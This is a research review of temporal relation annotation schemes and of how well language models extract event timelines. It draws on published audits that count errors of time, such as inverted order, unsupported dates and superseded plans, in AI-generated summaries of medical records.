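A news article with 50 events has 1,225 pairs of events. The annotators of TimeBank, the original TimeML corpus of 183 news articles, could link any pair they considered important, so a missing link might mean that the order was unclear or that no annotator had considered the pair. Four later projects chose pairs more systematically. All four used the same 36 TimeBank articles, so differences between them come from the rules rather than the texts. The agreement figures come from *Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025), which collected them.

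| Corpus | Pairs labelled | Relations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBank-Dense | All pairs within two adjacent sentences | Before, after, includes, is included, simultaneous, vague | 0.56–0.64 |
| MATRES | Pairs of verbs within two adjacent sentences, if both belong to the same time axis | Before, after, equal, vague, for start points only | 0.84 |
| TDDiscourse (manual part) | A sample of pairs more than one sentence apart | TimeBank-Dense's relations without vague | 0.69 |
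| NarrativeTime | All pairs in the document | TimeBank-Dense's relations plus overlap | 0.68 |

MATRES has the highest agreement partly because it excludes difficult events. Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, give the example of police who "tried to restore order" in a region where 51 people were killed. Restoring order was only an intention, so there is no clear answer to whether it came before or after the killings. Ning and colleagues put intentions and opinions on separate time axes and compared events only within an axis. Their kappa of 0.84 comes from two experts who labelled about 400 pairs after discarding every event that either expert considered off the main axis.

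The other change was to compare only when events start. In a trial, crowd workers compared either the starts of two events or their ends:

| | Start points | End points |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who passed the qualifying test | 50% | 11% |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers | 67% | 37% |
| Average time per answer | 33 seconds | 52 seconds |

Ning and colleagues suggest that writers often leave durations unstated because they expect readers to know, for example, that college takes four years. Readers then infer when an event ended, and their answers differ.

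Because MATRES drops end points, it is suitable for checking order but not duration. Its labels could contradict "After her divorce she began sertraline", which compares two starts. "She took sertraline for two years" depends on when the treatment ended, which the labels don't record. A verb such as "stopped" would help with order, because its start marks the end of the treatment, but it still wouldn't give a length. MATRES also keeps recurrent events and static conditions off the main axis, which excludes repeated illness before any events are compared.

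*TDDiscourse* (Naik, Breitfeller and Rose, 2019) labels 6,150 event pairs that were too far apart in the text for TimeBank-Dense. Its annotators' disagreements also suggest that judging when events end is the hard part. The two annotators chose opposite orders ("before" against "after") for only 52 of 1,500 test pairs, or about 3.5%. In nearly two-thirds of their disagreements, one chose a plain order and the other chose containment, as when one thinks a war was over before an evacuation and the other thinks it was still going on.

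However, some of the labels in TDDiscourse would be unreliable for judging faithfulness. Annotators could not answer "vague". They looked first for cues in the text, then used world knowledge about causes and prerequisites, and if neither was enough, they assumed that the event mentioned first had happened first or had lasted longer. A label from the last step doesn't establish that the source supports the order, though it is a sensible guess at the writer's meaning, so a summary that states the same order could still make an unsupported claim.

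In NarrativeTime, annotators place events on a timeline instead of judging pairs, and a program works out the relations. In the original version of *NarrativeTime*, Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky (2019) argued that pairwise annotation forces people to consider two events in isolation, whereas readers build a picture of the whole story. An event on the timeline can be bounded at both ends, at one end, or at neither. If Mary finds John working and then leaves, the text doesn't show when he started or stopped, so his work is unbounded and centred on the moment she found him. Events that have no clear place on the main timeline go on a branch. For example, if John had read a book before seeing the film of it, the reading goes on a branch that joins the timeline before the film, and its order relative to earlier events stays vague.

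NarrativeTime is valuable for checking summaries because it records what the source leaves unspecified. If the annotation leaves the end of an event open, a summary that gives an end needs support from elsewhere. The scheme loses some detail, since annotators may treat events as simultaneous when their exact order doesn't matter to the story. Agreement in a pilot on 3,500 words of fiction was only 0.58. For the final version of *NarrativeTime*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) re-annotated all of TimeBank-Dense with a kappa of 0.68, which is respectable for a scheme that covers every pair of events and includes end points.

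### What the labels could verify

The table assumes that annotators have already applied each scheme to the source and that someone then compares a summary with their labels.

| Scheme | Collapse | Inversion | Span | False precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeML | Yes, if the text separates the episodes and annotators create an instance of each | Yes, for linked pairs | Yes, where the text gives dates or durations | Yes, from the precision of normalised values |
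| THYME | Partly: can flag gaps but not date or count them | Yes, mainly by comparing containers | Yes, where dates anchor the start and end | Yes, with the added calendar values |
| i2b2 2012 | Only if each episode is a separate dated event | Yes, for linked pairs | Partly: dates and durations, but coarse relations | Yes, from normalised values |
| TimeBank-Dense | No | Yes, in adjacent sentences | Only whether one event contains another | No |
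| MATRES | No | Yes, for the starts of verbs in adjacent sentences | No | No |
| TDDiscourse | No | Yes, for sampled distant pairs, with some guessed labels | Only whether one event contains another | No |
| NarrativeTime | Only if the text mentions each episode separately | Yes, for all pairs on the timeline | Only overlap and containment | Partly: shows which starts and ends are unknown |

The schemes cover inversion errors best and collapse errors worst. To detect collapses, researchers could combine TimeML's separate instances, its "reinitiates" link and THYME's calendar anchors. They would still need a rule for deciding when a new mention of an illness refers to a new episode.

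"Vague" labels are meant to mark pairs of events whose order the source leaves open, and a summary shouldn't state an order for those pairs. But TimeBank-Dense also uses the label when annotators fail to reach a majority, and for any pair that mixes a general statement with a particular event. Ning and colleagues compared 1,783 pairs that appear in both TimeBank-Dense and their own corpus, MATRES. Of the 800 that TimeBank-Dense labels vague, 608 have a definite order of starts in MATRES. For example, one article describes how, when "it became clear" that controllers couldn't contact a plane, someone said a prayer. TimeBank-Dense labels this pair vague, while MATRES labels it "before". An auditor who treated every vague pair as unsupported would therefore wrongly flag many reasonable summaries for inventing an order.

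Labels confined to adjacent sentences leave out relations between events that are pages apart in the source, though summaries routinely put such events side by side. To test whether these distant relations can be inferred from local ones, Eirew and colleagues kept only the NarrativeTime relations within a sentence or between consecutive sentences and derived whatever followed from them. They recovered some distant relations, but most of the inferred relations still joined events close together in the text. Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro, in *TIMELINE*, count missing long-distance relations among the main weaknesses of earlier news datasets.

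Eirew and colleagues' own corpus, OmniTemp, labels every pair of selected events in 30 news summaries of about 500 words each, with inter-annotator agreement of 0.72 (kappa). To make this manageable, annotators first chose 15 to 18 important events per text. They excluded recurring events, which would be a poor choice for a psychiatric history.

Labelling every pair of events is impractical for a long record. The THYME sample averages about 147 events per document, so a record of 100 similar notes would contain nearly 15,000 events and more than 100 million pairs. Dating each event takes far less work, because the effort grows only in proportion to the number of events, and a program can then derive their order. Naik, Breitfeller and Rose derived relations this way for the automatic part of TDDiscourse, using dates that earlier annotators had assigned. Three people checked 100 of the derived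 relations, and all three accepted 99% of them. The method fails for events without dates. In one of their examples, police find the dismembered body of a kidnapped man. The text doesn't date the dismembering, but it must have happened after the kidnapping.

All the schemes in the table work within single documents, while a summary of ten years of care draws on hundreds. Some projects have worked across documents. FBK's *SemEval2015 TimeLine Dataset* comes from a task in which systems had to collect the events involving one person or organisation from several news articles and put them in order. In *Cross-document coreference*, Wright-Bettner, Palmer and colleagues worked on identifying mentions of the same thing across notes about colon cancer.

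For intermittent events, the crucial step is deciding which mentions refer to the same event. Under the TDDiscourse rules, two mentions do so only if they match in participants, time, place and whether the event really happened. The 2014 and 2019 episodes would therefore be two events. But a note from March 2019 might say only "depression, on and off work", with no start date. An annotator who links this to the "depression" of January 2015 merges two episodes four years apart, and the reference timeline then contains the same collapse error it was meant to detect.

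## How well models extract temporal relations from text

Dating every event in a ten-year record by hand is slow, so a large audit would need a model to build the reference timeline. Temporal relation extraction is the task of labelling how events in a text relate in time. With a reliable extractor, an auditor could run it on the source and check a summary's dates and order against the resulting timeline.

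Most studies score extractors by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true relations it finds). Micro-F1 pools all the relations, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each label, so a rare relation such as "overlaps" counts as much as a common one such as "before".

### Complete networks from short narratives

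In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether models could label every pair of events in a story with one of Allen's thirteen relations. They wrote the 360 English narratives themselves. The narratives have a median of 241 words and 17 events, and together contain 101,880 pairs of events. Only 22 mention a year or a day of the month, so the models had to infer most of the order from tense and from phrases such as "twelve days later".

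The evaluation covered five models, most of them small or fast versions. Each model received a passage and a numbered list of the events in it, and had to write a grid with one row and one column per event and a relation in every cell. Only the cells above the diagonal count towards the score. The cells below it hold the same pairs in reverse order, which shows whether a model's answers contradict each other.

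| Model | Cells answered | Accuracy, all pairs | Macro-F1, all pairs | Accuracy, answered cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60% | 0.452 | 0.270 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48% | 0.350 | 0.215 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 58% | 0.328 | 0.128 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 35% | 0.202 | 0.119 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.049 |
| Always answering "before" | 100% | 0.607 | 0.058 | – |

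No model matched the accuracy of always answering "before", which is right for 61% of pairs. But that strategy misses all twelve other relations, so four models beat it on macro-F1.

Most of the accuracy gap comes from miscounted symbols. A passage with 17 events needs 17 symbols in each row. If a model writes 18, the parser can't identify the extra one, so it discards the whole row and every cell in it counts as wrong. The parser discarded 18% of DeepSeek's rows for having the wrong number of symbols, and more than three-quarters of those were off by exactly one.

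Sakhawat and colleagues then wrote a second parser, which aligns a faulty row from the left and again from the right, and keeps the cells where the two alignments match. Suppose a row for five events has six symbols: a dash for the event itself, then before, before, before, after, after. Both alignments put "before" in the second and third columns and "after" in the fifth, so only the fourth column stays empty. The parser then fills what gaps it can from the other half of the grid. This raised DeepSeek's coverage from 60% to 84% and its macro-F1 from 0.270 to 0.301, and brought its accuracy to the same level as always answering "before".

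Longer passages were also harder. Under the original parser, DeepSeek answered at least 96.8% of cells in passages with 8 to 15 events but only 34% in passages with more than 40, and its accuracy on the cells it did answer fell from 82% to 69%. Because the answered cells come mostly from short passages, the overall score of 0.753 is probably too optimistic for longer texts such as a ten-year record, which would contain far more than 40 events.

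The models recognised "before" and "after" best, with F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.56 for DeepSeek, followed by containment at about 0.4. No model scored above 0.07 on either overlap relation. DeepSeek labelled 24% of the "overlaps" pairs as "before", which is wrong only about whether the first event ended before the second began. Getting that comparison wrong was also the most common mistake overall, appearing in 68% to 74% of the wrong answers from the four main models. In the invented record, the woman's second episode of depression overlaps her course of sertraline. Labelling this pair "before" would mean that she started treatment after she had recovered.

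The scores for the two overlap relations are rough, because those relations make up only 2.5% of the pairs. The faulty "meets" labels in the reference networks matter less, since merging "meets" into "before" raises DeepSeek's macro-F1 only to 0.283. A larger uncertainty is how well a person would score, because Sakhawat and colleagues haven't measured agreement between annotators.

Flashbacks were the hardest case for the two strongest models. On the "before" and "after" pairs it answered, DeepSeek was right at least 91% of the time when the story, the event list or both gave the earlier event first, but only 74% of the time when both gave the later event first. Gemini's accuracy was 38% or lower whenever the list gave the later event first, whatever the order in the story, so it seems to have relied on the list. Case files contain many flashbacks because each new note tends to retell the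 history.

### Why consistent timelines can still be wrong

Looking for contradictions can reveal bad extractions from some models, but it wouldn't have helped much with DeepSeek. DeepSeek was wrong on a quarter of the pairs it answered, but it contradicted itself between the two halves of the grid on only 0.3% of pairs. Of the 242 networks it completed, 212 were satisfiable, close to the rate for the human annotations. An extraction can be wrong without containing a contradiction, for example if it moves a divorce from 2016 to 2013 and the resulting timeline is still possible.

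Sakhawat and colleagues also used a solver to find the satisfiable network closest to each model's answers. DeepSeek's accuracy over all pairs rose from 45% to 59%, but nearly all of the gain came from filling cells that DeepSeek had left empty. On the cells it had already answered, the solver changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Writing "before" in every empty cell, without the solver, raised accuracy over all pairs to 70%.

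Logical inference could correct few of the models' errors because the errors cluster. A model that has correctly labelled two relations that together imply a third should be able to derive the third. Only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on pairs two or more sentences apart were failures to do this. In the rest, it usually lacked the correct premises too. The models mostly failed at reading the relations from the text, and checking the labels for logical consistency afterwards cannot recover a relation that the model misread.

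### Whole graphs against one pair at a time

Eirew and colleagues found more benefit from enforcing consistency. In 2025 they prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to produce a document's whole temporal graph in one response, without training examples. They compared this with the strongest earlier prompting method, which takes one pair of events at a time and tries each possible relation until the model outputs "yes".

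In their full method, the model first describes the timeline in ordinary prose, then labels all the pairs. It does this five times, and a solver picks the contradiction-free graph that best fits the five sets of answers.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, pair by pair | GPT-4o, whole graph with all steps | Best trained model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES | 56.6 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| TimeBank-Dense | 42.8 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
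| NarrativeTime (18 events per document) | 49.3 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| OmniTemp | 67.2 | 74.5 | 80.7 |

The scores are F1 percentages. The comparison somewhat favours the whole-graph method, because it was run five times and the budget allowed only one run of the pairwise method. A single whole-graph run with the prose timeline scored 68.5 on OmniTemp, barely above the pairwise method's 67.2, and scored lower than the pairwise method on TimeBank-Dense. The whole-graph method has a clearer advantage in speed and cost. For an OmniTemp document of about 16 events, the pairwise method took seven minutes, cost $0.70 and produced 29 contradictions on average. One whole-graph run took about a minute, cost around $0.03 and produced ten contradictions or fewer.

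A simple majority vote over the five runs scored 72.4 on OmniTemp and 58.0 on MATRES. The solver raised these scores to 74.5 and 63.0. It probably helped here because it was given the number of runs that supported each label and could change labels with weak support. The solver in the Allen study was given only one answer per cell, with no measure of confidence.

The OmniTemp and MATRES scores are weak evidence of how well models extract duration or recurrence, because both datasets compare only when events start and leave out recurring events.

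### Trained extractors

Small models trained on labelled news still do better than general models given only a prompt. *WISTERIA* (Do, Halftermeyer and Dao, 2026) compares eight trained systems. The best F1 on TimeBank-Dense is 0.831, from the paper's own system, and the best on MATRES is 0.857, from a 2024 system called MuLCo. Both systems build on BERT-base, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards.

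The 0.831 on TimeBank-Dense isn't comparable to the 56.9% in the previous table, because Do and colleagues exclude the label "vague" from scoring, while Eirew and colleagues only withhold credit for correct "vague" answers. A high score without "vague" doesn't show that an extractor can tell when the source leaves the order of events open. An auditor needs an extractor with that ability to catch a summary that invents an order.

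Both datasets also cover only events in the same or adjacent sentences. On the manually labelled part of TDDiscourse, where the events are further apart, the best F1 in the comparison is 0.568. Do and colleagues' own system reaches 0.497. It picks out the few surrounding words most relevant to each pair of events, and on TimeBank-Dense it does best with eight words. On the distant pairs, using more than one or two words hardly helped, presumably because the evidence isn't near either event. Since summaries bring distant events together, 0.568 is a better guide to an extractor's usefulness than 0.857.

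### Hospital notes

The highest scores on hand-labelled clinical text come from fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on discharge summaries from the i2b2 2012 corpus. The model averaged a micro-F1 of 89.15% over three runs on 27,736 relations from 120 unseen summaries. Without fine-tuning, the best model in the study reached 58% when given one example of each relation, while always answering "before" would score 54%.

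The best single run shows where the remaining errors lie:

| True relation | Model answered "before" | Model answered "after" | Model answered "overlap" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13,962 | 247 | 904 | 15,113 |
| After | 312 | 1,889 | 528 | 2,729 |
| Overlap | 623 | 326 | 8,945 | 9,894 |

The model recovered 1,889 of the 2,729 "after" relations, or 69%, compared with 92% of the "before" relations. This gap has little effect on the overall score because "after" relations make up only a tenth of the test set. In most of its 2,940 errors, though, the model confused order with overlap. It reversed the order in 559 cases, about 2% of all relations.

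Even a system with a perfect score on this corpus would not give an auditor enough information. The corpus's "before" label also covers conditions that began earlier and were still going on, so it doesn't establish that an illness had ended. Nearly half of the relations link an event to the time of its section in the summary rather than to another event.

The fine-tuned model also lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar text. When He and colleagues tested it on 1,000 relations from published case reports, its micro-F1 was about 62%. These relations were split equally among the three labels, which makes the test harder because "after" is more common. But the model would still have scored about 84% if its recall on each label had matched the best i2b2 run, so most of the drop must have other causes, such as differences in the writing or the annotation rules. A hospital would have to test such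 an extractor on a sample of its own psychiatric notes before applying it to them.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Some of what counts as an extractor's error is an error in the labels. Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, asked open models for the dates of each diagnosis and symptom in 42 French hospital reports. With no examples in the prompt, 61% of the dates that a model called Qwen2.5 gave for rare disease diagnoses exactly matched the reference. A human reviewer who read the reports judged 85% of them correct. (The article's discussion gives the rise as 0.53 to 0.85, but its results show that the 0.53 belongs to another setting, which rose to 0.72.)

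Several of the wrongly penalised answers concerned recurrence. One report described an epileptic seizure in 2013, then eight or nine seizures a year in 2015 and three a year in 2018. The annotators had labelled only the 2013 seizure, so the model lost marks for the dates 2015 and 2018. In another report, it lost marks for dating a "relapse of the disease" to 2012, because the annotators had not marked "the disease" as an event. When a benchmark's labels have gaps like these, an extractor loses marks for finding the later episodes that an auditor needs.

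The model also made real errors. It sometimes applied a date to the wrong events, such as using the date of a weight measurement for findings later in the text. When the report gave no date, it tended to choose one anyway instead of answering "None". An extractor that does this would make a summary's invented date look supported. F1 for symptoms also fell to between 0.29 and 0.36 when the date was more than about 2,000 characters from the symptom.

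Labels generated by a program are riskier still. Polisetty and Godavarthi (2026), in *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, trained models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two large collections of intensive-care records. The labels came from a set of rules that found time expressions, converted them to dates and compared the dates. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 97.3% on MIMIC-IV, but a physician who reviewed 200 of the rule-made labels found only 160 correct. The 97.3% therefore measures how well the model reproduces the rules' output, including their errors.

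### Cancer treatment timelines

Cancer treatment comes closest in this research to an intermittent event over a long record. Patients receive a drug in cycles, stop, and often start another. In *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text*, Yao, Goldner and colleagues (2025) built treatment timelines from patients' notes at two American medical centres. The 51 colorectal cancer patients in the test set have 7,357 notes, or about 144 each.

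Each entry in a timeline gives a treatment, a date and a relation, which is whether the treatment took place, began or ended on that date. In one example, the patient received carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, on 18 July, 8 August, 29 August, 19 September and 24 October 2013. The first four doses are three weeks apart, and the last is five weeks after the fourth. A doctor would call the three-week breaks part of a single course, so "carboplatin from July to October 2013" isn't a collapse error. The list doesn't show whether the longer break was a delay or a deliberate pause.

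Yao and colleagues compared EntityBERT, a small model they trained for the task, with larger general models given a few examples. In the easier version of the task, the models received the correct treatment mentions and time expressions and only had to relate them. In the harder version, the system started from the raw notes. The scores are F1 percentages averaged over patients, and a date counts as correct if the month and year match.

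| Cancer | Test patients | EntityBERT, mentions given | EntityBERT, raw notes | Llama 3.1 70B, mentions given | Llama 3.1 70B, raw notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 8 | 95 | 61 | 74 | 56 |
| Breast | 35 | 97 | 63 | 70 | 48 |
| Melanoma | 10 | 91 | 39 | 71 | 38 |
| Colorectal | 51 | 83 | 56 | 68 | 38 |

An auditor starts from raw notes, so the lower scores are the relevant ones. Part of the drop comes from errors in finding the time expressions. The tool that found them for EntityBERT had a precision of 57% and a recall of 84% on an earlier set of notes. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and newer general models may well do better.

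The errors in starts and ends are especially damaging for intermittent treatment. On the colorectal development set, the correct timelines contain 82 "begins on" entries and 73 "ends on" entries. Given raw notes, Llama 2 70B produced 381 "begins on" entries and 281 "ends on" entries. Spurious starts and stops can split one course of treatment into several, so an auditor who trusted them would wrongly conclude that an accurate summary had left out gaps in treatment.

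The system also made the opposite error. One patient began a new combination of drugs in February, and the notes record that from May through August the patient was under "observation alone", off all chemotherapy. The system produced no entry showing that treatment had stopped. A summary describing continuous treatment from February onward would have agreed with the extracted timeline but contradicted the notes.

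### Which errors an extractor can screen for

An extractor can help find an error only if the error is common compared with the extractor's own mistakes. Inversions are the most promising case. In the best run by He and colleagues, the model gave the correct order for 88.8% of the 17,842 relations that were truly "before" or "after", and the opposite order for 3.1%.

Suppose a set of summaries makes 1,000 claims about order, 20 of which are inverted, and the extractor performs as well on the sources as it did in that run. An auditor who flags every claim that contradicts the extractor will catch about 18 of the 20 inversions and wrongly flag about 31 correct claims. This is useful because it leaves a person 49 claims to check instead of 1,000. But counting every flag as an error would give an error rate of 4.9% when the true rate is 2%. If 100 of the claims were inverted, about 89 of 117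 flags would be right.

These figures are optimistic for a multi-year record because they apply when the text is familiar and the auditor has matched each event in the summary to the right event in the source. Distant pairs of events and flashbacks would add errors.

| Error in the summary | What the extractor must find | Nearest evidence | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Which event came first | 3.1% of orders reversed on familiar discharge summaries (He and colleagues) | Screening, with a person checking each flag |
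| Wrong or invented date | The date of the event, or that there is none | F1 of 39% to 63% from raw notes, to the nearest month (Yao and colleagues) | Suggesting passages to read |
| Wrong duration | Both the start and the end | Over four times too many starts in one set of timelines (Yao and colleagues) | Only where the source states the duration or both dates |
| Wrong overlap, such as "still depressed when she started her job" | Partial overlap | F1 of 0.07 or less (Sakhawat and colleagues) | None yet |
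| Wrong frequency | How often something happened | Almost no frequencies in the French data (Bannour and colleagues) | Untested |
| Collapse | Separate episodes and the gap between them | One missed treatment gap, but no rate (Yao and colleagues) | None without a person reading the source |

Collapse errors are the hardest to screen for because detecting them relies on the tasks extractors do worst. The extractor has to find at least two episodes, keep them separate and establish that the condition was absent in between. A lack of mentions doesn't establish absence, since a patient can be ill for a year without seeing a doctor. The best evidence is an explicit statement, such as "in remission" or "off all chemotherapy", and an extractor that misses the statement also misses the gap between episodes.

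An extractor is therefore more useful for collapses as a search tool that favours recall over precision. When Bannour and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a list of all the dates in each report, it found 92% of the correct dates for rare disease diagnoses, but only 13% of its answers were right, so a person would have to check seven or eight answers for each correct date. That is too inaccurate for automatic scoring, but it could be a reasonable way to find the passages in a 144-note record where an illness or treatment might have stopped and restarted.

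## Errors of time found in summaries of medical records

Extractors can't yet count errors of time by themselves, so the best evidence comes from people who compared summaries with their sources. Several teams have done this with medical records since 2025. Most were measuring general quality and came across errors of time along the way, so some report a count and others only a description. Their sources are also short. No audit that counted these errors in summaries used more than one hospital admission per patient.

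### Old findings reported as new

An emergency physician's note usually opens with a "one-liner", a sentence giving the patient's age, relevant history and reason for coming in. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, tested whether GPT-4o could write one-liners for patients with an earlier hospital stay. The model could draw on notes from the most recent admission, which averaged 5,598 words per patient. It selected about half of these notes and wrote the one-liner from them.

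In early trials, when the prompt contained no example one-liners, the model repeatedly presented chronic conditions as acute complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. Suppose the woman in the invented record had a normal heart tracing in 2019 and came to an emergency department with chest pain in 2021. A one-liner that presented the 2019 tracing as current could falsely reassure the doctor about her heart.

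Golchini and colleagues call the first error "timeline collapse", but it differs from a collapse error because the model misstates when a condition began rather than filling the gaps between episodes. In both errors, the model misplaces events relative to the present.

Golchini and colleagues greatly reduced these errors, but did not eliminate them, by adding three physician-written one-liners from similar cases to each prompt. They noticed the errors while developing the prompt and give no count of them with or without the examples. Their main evaluation, on 99 emergency visits, covered only summaries written with examples, so it can't show how much the examples helped.

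The audit also provides limited evidence about long records. Golchini and colleagues describe the task as synthesis across several earlier admissions, but the model received only the latest note of each type from a single admission. Those notes probably retell some older history, but the model never had to reconcile years of separate notes.

### How physicians' own one-liners compare

The main evaluation compared the model's one-liners with those that the treating physicians had written. For each visit, one of 21 emergency physicians judged the two sentences without knowing which came from the model.

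| Average rating out of 5 | GPT-4o | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.88 | 3.21 |

The raters preferred the model's sentence for 50 visits and the physician's for 38, and had no preference for 11.

The accuracy gap of 0.78 points (95% interval about 0.5 to 1.1) probably exaggerates the model's advantage. The treating physicians had examined and talked to their patients, while the raters saw only the notes available to the model. If a physician included something a patient had mentioned that wasn't in those notes, a rater could not confirm it and might have marked the physician down. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 visits where the physician's sentence gave a different reason for the visit from the one supplied to the model. They say that some of the bias remains and call their estimates likely upper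 bounds.

The accuracy rating also covers every kind of fact, so it doesn't show whether the model or the physicians handled time better. Some written comments suggest that physicians make errors of time too. One rater preferred the model's sentence because it "actually gets the date right", and another because it made clear that many of the patient's problems came from a recent hospital stay. But the raters commented on only 55 of the 99 visits, and nobody counted the errors of time in either set of sentences, so it is still unknown whether GPT-4o makes fewer of them than a physician.

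### Wrong order and unsupported times in phone calls

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) give counts of time errors, but for events that span minutes or hours. They studied phone calls in which a doctor at one hospital asks a cardiologist at another to accept a patient with a suspected heart attack. Speech recognition software transcribed each call, with 1.4% of words wrong in a sample of six calls, and GPT-4o summarized the transcript. Two residents (doctors in specialist training) then listened to the recording and rated the summary.

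Two of the 31 summaries (6.5%, 95% interval about 2% to 21%) listed events in the wrong order. Seven (23%, interval about 11% to 40%) contained times that the callers never stated, such as a clock time or the number of minutes since the pain began. These times were unsupported but not necessarily wrong. Between seven and nine summaries had at least one of these problems, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

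The prompt probably caused some of the unsupported times, because it required the model to "provide the number of minutes since the chest pain started", whether or not the callers had mentioned it. Calculating that number requires both the time the pain began and the time of the call. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking only for timing that the callers explicitly discussed.

The true counts may be higher, because the residents scored each summary on eight general qualities, such as accuracy and organization, and described particular errors only if they chose to comment. One resident commented especially thoroughly, often on timing, and was one of the two raters for all five summaries with the most disagreement. Agreement on the scores was slight, with an average weighted kappa of 0.19.

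The same residents rated the summaries 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy on average. A set of summaries can therefore get good general ratings, like those in the emergency study, even when nearly a quarter of them contain unsupported times.

### Plans and suspicions reported as facts

In several of the transfer calls, the referring doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, but the summary reported it as given. This is partly an error of time, because it turns a possible future event into a past one.

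*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Each summary covered one note, and the median note was about 800 words long. Two residents checked each summary against its note and found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, information absent from the note in 42%, and relevant omissions in 47%.

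Williams and colleagues have no category for errors of time, but at least three of the ten inaccuracies they list for GPT-4 involve one. Two summaries gave an interim plan as the final plan. One of them included instructions to follow up laboratory results and psychiatric recommendations, although the doctors had since decided that the patient was safe to go home. A third concerned a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received.

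Physicians can also make this kind of error. A rater in the emergency study noted that both the model and the physician said a patient had a clot in a vein that drains the brain. Doctors had first suspected a clot, but the final scan did not appear to show one.

A record that covers ten years is likely to contain more superseded plans and diagnoses than a shorter one. If a summary presents one of these as current, an auditor who checks only whether the statement appears in the source would miss the error, because the source does contain the old plan or suspected diagnosis. The auditor also has to check whether a later note replaced it.

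### Dates missing from the source

A model can make errors of time even when the source contains no narrative to misread. Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, gave Llama 3 structured data on 25 patients who had pancreatic surgery at Heidelberg University Hospital. The data listed diagnoses, treatments and dates under headings in rough chronological order. From these lists, the model wrote the medical history and the course of treatment in German. Two errors of time were frequent:

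- About a third of the summaries gave the wrong age, sometimes by several years. The data included the date of birth and the discharge date, but the model had to calculate the gap between them. This is a span error.
- Half gave a wrong date for the patient's first clinical presentation, often because the model used the date of the first diagnosis. The two dates were the same for only two patients.

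With only 25 summaries, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 17% to 52% for age and 30% to 70% for the date of first presentation.

The data did not include the date of first presentation, so the model gave the date of another event instead. An auditor who only checked whether the date appeared in the source would miss this error. When Ganzinger and colleagues supplied the missing date, the model used it correctly. Adding the current date to the prompt helped less with ages. The model subtracted the years correctly but ignored the month and day, so an age could still be off by one year.

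Individual summaries contained other errors of time. One said that a patient's nausea had eased from the third day after surgery, but the data showed that it persisted. Another mentioned a change to a patient's blood pressure medication but not that the patient later stopped taking it because of side effects. The patient's family doctor, who receives the summary, could easily assume that the patient was still taking it.

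Ganzinger and colleagues found that adding one or two randomly chosen examples to the prompt made these summaries worse. The model copied sentence structures from the examples even when they did not suit the new patient. The emergency study reports a benefit from examples, but it used three chosen for their similarity to the case, and it also used a different model, language and type of source. The benefit may therefore not carry over to other systems.

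### Tagging errors and summary errors in CliniCIRCA

The largest count of errors of time comes from an audit of CliniCIRCA, a timeline system by Zhang and colleagues. The audit covered 52 notes averaging 1,774 words, each about a single hospital admission. CliniCIRCA uses Gemini 2.5 Pro in three stages to extract events from a note, tag each event with a date, a date range or a label such as "before admission", and write a summary from the tagged events.

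Human annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked every tagged event. They found 629 errors among 15,891 events, and 608 of them concerned time. The model gave 3.8% of events a wrong date or label and made other errors in about 0.1%.

Some other models showed a similar contrast. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, averaged 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the meaning of events but only 2.67 for tagging their times. But an AI judge assigned these scores, and it was unreliable on some errors of time.

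Some of the 608 errors would not mislead a reader. In 175 of them, the model gave a date to something that should have had none. Of these, 151 were drugs patients were already taking when they arrived, which the model tagged with a date instead of "before admission". If that date is the day of admission, a reader could wrongly conclude that the hospital had started the treatment. The other 24 were demographic facts, such as a patient's sex, where a date is unnecessary but harmless.

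The reverse error, dating a condition that began in hospital to before admission, could do more damage. One patient, who had been paralysed for about thirty years, became depressed during a three-week hospital stay after their breathing deteriorated. The model dated the depression correctly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the label "before admission" would have hidden that it began in hospital.

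The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported 602 errors of time in the same tags, almost exactly the human total. But only about two-thirds of the errors on the two lists were the same, so comparing only the totals would greatly overstate the judge's accuracy. The judge missed 169 of the 175 unsupported dates. It also reported 200 errors that the annotators did not, including 136 that concerned date ranges or dates it marked as too coarse.

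The annotators corrected the tags before the model wrote the summaries. The figures for the summaries therefore measure only the errors the model introduced while writing up a correct timeline. In ordinary use, errors in the tags would also carry over into the summaries.

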